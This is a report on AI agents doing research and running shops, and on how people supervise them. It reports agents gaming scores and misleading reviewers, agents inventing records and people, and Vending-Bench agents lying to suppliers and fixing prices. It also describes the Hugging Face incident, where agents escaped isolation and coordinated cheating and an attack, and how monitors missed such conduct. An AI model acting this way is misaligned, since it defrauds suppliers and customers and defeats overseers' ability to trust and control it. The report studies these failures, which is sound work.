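Kirgis and colleagues tried a more demanding kind of review, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

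They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The question in one was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that developers control by changing the network's weights. The task in the other was to create an alarm that goes off when changes in the data make a model that predicts from tables less accurate. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and credit for renting processors.

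The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one bug, which was in the software that ran the agents. But the original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
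| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

In the personality paper, the agent picked its five main traits by hand, and the results did not extend to a larger set of ten. The agent trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words, so a model that had learned only the vocabulary would have scored well.

In the alarm paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's own alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on data that had really changed, where guessing scores 0.5. The paper described the alarm in two incompatible ways, and Nguyen thought the method already existed under either description.

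Kirgis and colleagues don't say how many hours the two reviews took, but they write that grading in such depth takes experts days, which is why they could study only two papers. The reviewers also had an advantage, because Nguyen already knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried were useless. The agents' first drafts were so obscure that the team asked for a more readable rewrite, and even then Nguyen couldn't tell quickly what was important.

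AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults, but listed the serious ones among numerous minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started over. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show that it could tell good papers from bad ones.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents' papers hid or misrepresented results. Five helper agents invented or misreported a result, but the lead agent, which had been instructed to double-check their work, caught all five.

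The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the project's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But the faults are specific enough for others to check, and a rerun of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

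### Automated alignment researchers

Agents have done much better at research where they can use a score to judge whether an idea worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs), in small models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes, receive a score and share the result with the others.

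On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the baseline is the score of the untrained model and the optimum is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would average one third in the ordinary way, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by doing well on a single test. Chen and colleagues also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

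Chen and colleagues kept one extra test for each problem hidden from the agents. On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on this hidden test. They then tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and under Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements mostly carried over. When the agents had only one test to aim at, their methods did not generalise.

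For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were all equally good, the top scorer would still land about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value by chance. The held-out test is better evidence for the agents' methods, because nobody used its results to choose the top-scoring method. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than runs in which the agents chose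 their own direction.

The agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to check by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw the result, so that it couldn't invent a better rationale afterwards. Reading all the papers at an hour each would take one person about 40 working weeks. Chen and colleagues delegated the routine review to Claude, which checked the code for forbidden data and compared the code with the description.

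After the runs, an AI monitor searched the records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. In eight, it had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. However, the same model wrote the methods and confirmed the cheating, so shared blind spots may have hidden some cases. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

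In an early trial of more practical use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% in a Petri audit of the ten problems, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The audit covers only those ten problems, so similar scores don't mean the two versions are equally safe.

### The enzyme dispute

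In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study, work that would take an expert weeks or months.

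One agent noticed a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists then ran laboratory experiments, which suggested the new system might also be programmable. Its function is still unknown. No outside scientists had reviewed the preprint when Anthropic announced the discovery.

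24tv.ua's *Лаборатория Anthropic совершила научный прорыв, что затмевает легендарную технологию CRISPR*, citing The Verge, reports that the agents processed 210 million tokens. One person would need more than 10,000 hours to read that much ordinary English, so few people would want to inspect the search itself. Laboratory experiments test the outcome without this reading and can show that a selected lead is real, but they can't reveal a better lead among the genes that the agents passed over.

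A few days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned how much of the discovery was Claude's. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. According to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, the team had studied the system for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. Mestre worried that Anthropic might use research shared with Claude to train later versions. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biologists had no access to records of that input.

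Both accounts could be true, since two groups can find the same thing independently. Anthropic's chief executive said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme at the centre of the discovery, and that Anthropic credits Claude with recognising the repeats and an additional protein as parts of a larger system.

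Outsiders can't do much to settle the matter. Mestre's team has not published its findings, so nobody else can compare them with Claude's in detail, and only Anthropic can search Claude's training data. Anthropic could repeat the search for the system with a version of Claude trained before the Copenhagen team shared its main results. If that version succeeded, it would show that Claude didn't need the team's help. A failure would prove little, because an older version would also be less capable.

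The laboratory results can't show whether Claude found the enzyme system unaided or had absorbed a hint from specialists, because the system is equally real either way. The difference affects how far people should trust the next search. If Claude found the system unaided, the same method might well find others, but if it had absorbed a hint, its success is much weaker evidence of how it would do without one.

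### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much Claude contributes to its own AI research. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does the work without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

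By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic's own models produced these ratings. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then researched how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

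A slightly generous rater could substantially raise the share of work that Claude leads. About 64% of the work was at AL3, and moving a tenth of that up one level would add about six percentage points to the share. But a rater who was equally generous throughout couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the trend is probably more reliable than the 26% figure. People could check both by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves.

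The index also measures who did the work, but not how good it was. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that completed whole projects from a short prompt, which seems to meet the definition of "leads", but experts rejected both papers.

Human supervision is part of that definition, but Anthropic delegates most of the monitoring to AI. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month before the agents could act on them, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. BusinessToday gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts in 1,000. These figures imply that the system sent people at most about one transcript in a million.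 The staff who set the agents' tasks presumably also looked at many of the results, but the figures don't cover that.

### Research tasks without a clear test

Anthropic's index suggests that AI systems may soon do much of the research into whether their successors are safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this research could be badly misleading even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They focus on its final product, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own.

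Some researchers distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that have no clear test of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, since anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment about them is systematically wrong. Alignment research may include many such tasks, because nobody can safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the powerful system.

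If people judge AI-run research badly, training agents to win their approval will favour mistakes that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. They acknowledge that many such errors are easy to catch now, but expect them to become harder to catch as tasks become more difficult.

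The errors can compound when someone combines many studies. Suppose that ten papers each halve the odds that a system is scheming, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the papers provide no evidence if it is. The probability is then about 5%, or 50 times higher, although no paper contains a mistake in its data or calculations.

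The automated alignment researchers show how such a dependence could arise. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem, but 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique, as did 95% of those for power seeking. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each problem. A hundred studies by such agents might therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent studies.

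### Replication, held-out tests and outcomes

Scientists have often corrected errors that nobody could find by inspecting the reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues cite the aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to give it up. Similarly, reviewers could have other teams replicate AI research, test its predictions on data the agents never saw, and try its products in practice.

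AI is also making some of these checks easy to run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and 15 months later they were scoring close to the benchmark's maximum. A company could now have agents rerun every study before anyone relied on it.

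In the papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned, the agents supplied code that reproduced every result. Rerunning the studies would not have revealed the faults, which were in the choice of data and in the conclusions. Testing the claims on new data would have helped more, as the alarm's drop from 0.76 to 0.60 on real data suggests. But someone still had to see that artificial data were a poor substitute for real data, and a specialist had to point out that a few failed signals don't rule out all the others.

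Held-out tests worked well for Chen and colleagues, whose agents could not have passed them by luck or by memorising the visible tests. But the researchers had chosen problems for which people had already built several good tests. They name unknown and rare failures as the first weakness of their approach, since agents have nothing to optimise for when no test exists. A held-out test for deception won't reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

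Outcome tests work best when the answer is already known. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude analysed a laboratory's raw chemistry data in under 25 minutes and put a sample's purity at 96.4%. The laboratory's own figure was 96.33%, so checking the result meant comparing two numbers. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries came in fields where verification is fairly quick, whereas checking results in the life sciences is more complex and expensive. Further experiments may well show what the new enzyme system does.

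Replication and testing therefore seem a good way to catch errors in most of science, where a wrong result can be accepted for a few years and then overturned. They work less well for the safety of a powerful AI system, because the decisive test is to release it. Bowkis and colleagues fear that the damage could come before anyone corrected the mistake. Earlier tests can lower the risk, but somebody still has to judge how far their results apply to the released system.

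Researchers can at least measure how well people make such judgments by planting errors, as Naito recommends for audits. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and that a second team try to find them with AI help. Such a trial could show whether reviewers notice when ten papers share one doubtful assumption.

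## Trials of businesses run by AI

In several recent trials, an AI agent has run a shop for weeks or months. It chooses the stock, sets prices, deals with suppliers and sometimes hires staff. People mostly see summaries, although weekly financial results might make a business seem easier to review than a research programme. In autonomous product development, the agent also decides what to make, designs it and finds a manufacturer.

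Most of what an AI agent does when running a business is easy to follow one action at a time, but its conduct as a whole may not be. For example, anyone can read an email that asks a supplier for a discount because the shop orders 500 units a month. To know whether the email is honest, a reviewer has to know what the shop ordered, and from whom.

### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

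The shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others followed, so Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, so a manager who read only the announcement would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

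On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When they objected that it had no body, it began sending emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never happened, in which it was told that the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic still doesn't know what triggered the episode.

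Staff noticed because they were the customers and suppliers, and knew the facts. The notes alone would have misled anyone who relied on them.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes a business that did better than in the first. Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and opened machines in New York and London. The business mostly stopped making weekly losses. Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

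Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash, although Cash would have looked very successful to anyone who tracked only discounts. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses.

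Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". An engineer once proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other branded goods and ordered them from manufacturers. Many of its products made a decent profit. Clothius sold hats with the shop's name on them very cheaply, and Anthropic isn't sure why.

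Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the newsroom's agent started with $1,000 and bankrupted itself by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

### How Andon Labs supervises its agents

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Staff could still read almost every conversation with a customer, but the company called it unsustainable to read all of the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to one another as well.

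Andon Labs therefore delegated much of the review to other models. Some read short, overlapping stretches of messages as they arrived and looked for obvious harm. A reasoning model periodically read longer stretches of the history. Andon Labs admits that the first group often can't tell whether an agent's statement is true, because they see so little of the context.

An Andon Labs employee asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it ordered from Amazon. The agent described a program that filled a shopping cart and stopped before payment, and later gave the program's name and a list of its inputs. The program did not exist. The employee suspected this and threatened to shut the agent down, but the agent only promised to stop using the program. A reviewer who knew nothing about the agent's tools would have found its answer detailed and believable.

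Reading the chain of thought helped in another case. When asked for a monthly safety inspection report that didn't exist, a smaller OpenAI model invented one with a date and findings. It had already written in its chain of thought that it had no such file.

Some of the worst decisions never took effect, because a person had to approve every purchase. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody placed the order. Another agent held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It estimated that it had promised goods costing $493,345 for $40. After someone asked whether this was viable, it asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders.

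### A shop and a café in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent named Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

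Within two weeks of the store opening, Luna had made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the store, watched its employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. That entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, so it is weak evidence for the details.

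Andon Labs also opened a café in Sweden. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the café passed an inspection by the labour authorities. Sales figures are scarce. The news aggregator Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, another of the company's AI managers, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and accepted a loss on one event for the publicity.

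Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that he doubts people could run the original vending machine much better, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. A test with about 25 journalists at Fortune went less smoothly. They asked an agent named Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. It refused requests for firearms and recognised that a letter on hotel notepaper was forged. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before. The goods arrived just in time, so Vendo would have passed a test that checked only the outcome, even though its records had been false.

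### Vending-Bench

Trials in real shops are slow and no two shops are alike, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the current version, an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unsigned summary of the rules, the agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2 and goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. It finds products online and negotiates by email. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may come late, and customers may want refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end of the year.

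One run, which is scored with a single number, takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output. One person would need 3,000 to 5,000 hours to read that much ordinary English, or up to two and a half years of full-time work.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the best score by late September 2026 was GPT-6 Astra's average of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. This estimate was calculated rather than measured by having a person play for a year.

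The balance doesn't show how an agent earned the money, so a lower cost obtained through a false claim would look like good management in the accounts. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", which got it a 40% price cut. Claude World, a website that summarised the results, says the agent had also been buying from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier.

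Andon Labs also runs an "Arena", in which several agents have machines at the same location. Opus 4.6 persuaded three rival models there to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later in simulated time, denied having done so.

Later models behaved differently from one another, and neither honesty nor profit improved steadily.

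| Model | Average balance after one year | Conduct reported from the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, broke truces, ignored refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Concealed duplicate shipments as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |
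| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 | Fixed prices, lied to suppliers |

The details for Opus 5 come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which cautions that a simulation doesn't prove the model would do the same in a live business. The agents are also instructed to reach the highest possible balance, which encourages ruthlessness, and some models may treat the simulation as a game.

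Still, models given the same instructions behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 engaged in less price-fixing than earlier models and none of their deception, but also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that its successor, Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the lab's internal business simulations, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also earned disappointing sums, so dishonesty doesn't reliably increase earnings. A company that chose its agent by profit alone would learn nothing about whether the agent fixes prices or deceives.

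### Prices that rise without an agreement

Opus 4.6 proposed its cartel in writing, so a keyword search might have found the proposal. Pricing programs can reach a similar result without sending any messages, and a reviewer could not detect this from any single decision.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that each left pricing to a simple learning program. In every round, each program chose one of 15 prices, and customers tended to buy more from the cheaper firm. The programs couldn't communicate and knew nothing about the market at the start. Each kept a table with a value Q(s, p) for charging price p after seeing s, the pair of prices from the previous round. After each round it updated one value:

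new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (π + δ × highest Q available next round)

Here π is the profit just earned, α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. A program usually charged the price with the highest value but sometimes tried another at random, less often as the simulation went on.

Each item cost 1 to supply. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, while a single owner of both firms would have charged about 1.92. The researchers measured where profits ended up between those two cases:

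profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain was typically between 70% and 90%. In the main example it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

An inspector who saw one of these prices would see only a firm with a healthy profit margin. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The second program cut its own price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both then gradually raised their prices again. Each program had learned to punish undercutting, though nobody had programmed it to.

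A person could read a program's whole finished strategy in an hour, because 15 prices and two firms give only 225 possible pairs of previous prices to respond to. But a low price in one program's table of responses looks like competition. It works as a punishment only because of how the other program will respond, which is recorded in the other firm's table.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. If they set one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years, so the experiment provides little evidence about programs that learn from scratch in a real market. Calvano and colleagues replied that firms could train their programs in simulations first.

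Language models don't need this practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and left notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to seek high long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with its rival.

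The agents soon charged more than the competitive price under both versions of their instructions. Prices were higher when the instructions warned against actions that would undermine profitability than when they said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. With the warning, profits came close to those of a monopoly. The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. A company lawyer could easily approve either version, since both sound like ordinary business advice.

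*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from real markets in its study of German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They found the pattern because German stations have to report every price change to the authorities, and the records of either station alone would not have been enough.

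### The flash crash

Regulators had far more complete records of the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. They still took nearly five months to publish an explanation.

The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission described in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* how an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, which the selling program used as a measure of how much the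 market could absorb, so it sold faster.

Each program's rule could be explained in a sentence, but the crash came from how the rules interacted. The 2010 report's explanation was also incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. The report had not mentioned him, and economists still disagree about how much he contributed.

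But a limit can contain damage before anyone has explained it. In the futures market, the exchange's automatic rule paused trading for five seconds when prices were about to move too far. Prices began to recover after the pause, long before anyone understood the fall. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

### Accounts, limits and auditors

Companies have long depended on decisions that no senior person reviews. The head of a supermarket chain doesn't approve each price or read each email to a supplier. The chain sets budgets and spending limits, and usually has different people order goods and pay for them. Clerks match each invoice to an order and a delivery. Once a year, outside auditors test a sample of transactions and check the company's figures directly with banks and customers. On this view, a business run by AI needs good bookkeeping more than someone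 to read 100 million tokens.

The trials support this for losses that fall on the business itself. Requiring approval for purchases stopped the $5 MacBooks. A rule against selling below cost would have ended the happy hour at the first sale. Comparing Vendo's notes with receipts would have exposed the missing purchases in minutes, and tracking revenue after refunds and credits would have shown what Seymour Cash was doing. None of these checks requires anyone to understand why the agent made the mistake.

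The evidence has to come from records that the agent can't write, such as those of the bank or the supplier, because an agent that can invent a safety inspection can presumably invent an invoice. Separating duties also achieves less if one model does every job. For example, Claudius and Seymour Cash had different titles, but neither identified a problem with the onion contract.

That contract was for 400 pounds of onions at 65 cents a pound, or $260. It was illegal regardless of its size, but auditors would hardly look at a sum that small because they concentrate on errors large enough to affect the accounts as a whole. Financial controls are therefore a poor way to find conduct that is wrong for reasons other than the money involved.

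They work even less well when the business gains at somebody else's expense. A cartel, or a lie that gets a lower price from a supplier, raises profits while the company's accounts remain accurate. Auditors could adapt one of their existing methods and ask suppliers in writing what the agent had told them. This should expose the unpaid goods that GPT-6 Sol kept and the false terms that Opus 5.5 claimed. It wouldn't expose two pricing programs that had learned not to undercut each other. Detecting that requires data from the whole market and preferably an experiment like the one Calvano and colleagues ran.

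Outside auditors are also rarely the first to detect fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2024* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2024) examined 1,921 cases of fraud by people against their own employers. External audits first detected 3% of them and tips 43%, and more than half of the tips came from employees. In Project Vend, too, colleagues who happened to know better spotted the imaginary Sarah and the onion law. Anthropic's office had many such people, whereas Andon Market opened with two full-time employees, and Petersson expects the chief operating officers of the future not to have "that many colleagues".

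## Messages between AI systems

Anthropic's staff could read what Claudius and Seymour Cash wrote to each other overnight, because there were only two agents and both wrote ordinary English. With larger groups, three things can stop a person from following the exchange. The agents may send more messages than anyone has time to read. Their wording may drift so far from ordinary language that someone who reads every message still can't understand it. They may also send each other numbers from inside the models instead of words.

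### Ten thousand agents on one problem

According to OpenAI, the agents behind its Navier–Stokes proof sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. The successful group had about 10,000 agents. At ten seconds a message, one person would need 7,500 hours to read all the messages, or nearly four years of full-time work. Keeping pace with the agents would have taken about 85 people reading around the clock for the 88 hours the agents were writing.

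The agents produced about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent. If a message takes ten seconds to read, it has perhaps 55 tokens, so the messages made up about 0.1% of the output. One person would need more than 3,000 years to read the whole output. Someone who reads only the messages learns what the agents told one another, but not whether they described their work accurately.

Lean checked the proof, so nobody had to read any of this to learn whether the theorem was true. But OpenAI's staff needed to know which approaches were promising. When they passed ideas between groups, they had Codex, the company's coding agent, choose the most useful ones. They therefore relied on Codex's review to steer the project, and if it overlooked a good idea, probably nobody noticed.

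Lean also can't show whether any of the agents did anything outside their task that OpenAI would have forbidden. OpenAI says it isolated and monitored them as strictly as it does in all its evaluations of frontier models, but other OpenAI agents had escaped that kind of isolation two months earlier.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to write to one another during a cybersecurity test, although the company had meant to keep them apart. They worked together on ways to cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board, nearly all posted in less than a week.

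Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI on three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them the contents of the board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had thought and done. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, which one person could read in 175 hours, or a little over four weeks of full-time work. The transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens each. Even at one million tokens each, one person would need 65,000 hours to read them, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

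The investigators would have learned little from the messages alone. The first one on the board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The words are English, but a reader has to know that ARV010841 is the bug the agent was supposed to exploit, and that "no consumer" means the rest of the program never uses the bug's output. Other agents often understood such messages immediately, and METR suggests this was because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, which had coordinated much of the cheating.

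They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model read every transcript twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. Other agents read the most striking finds and wrote reports on them, and the investigators read selected passages themselves. The reports came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from several searches.

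The AI reviewers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI.

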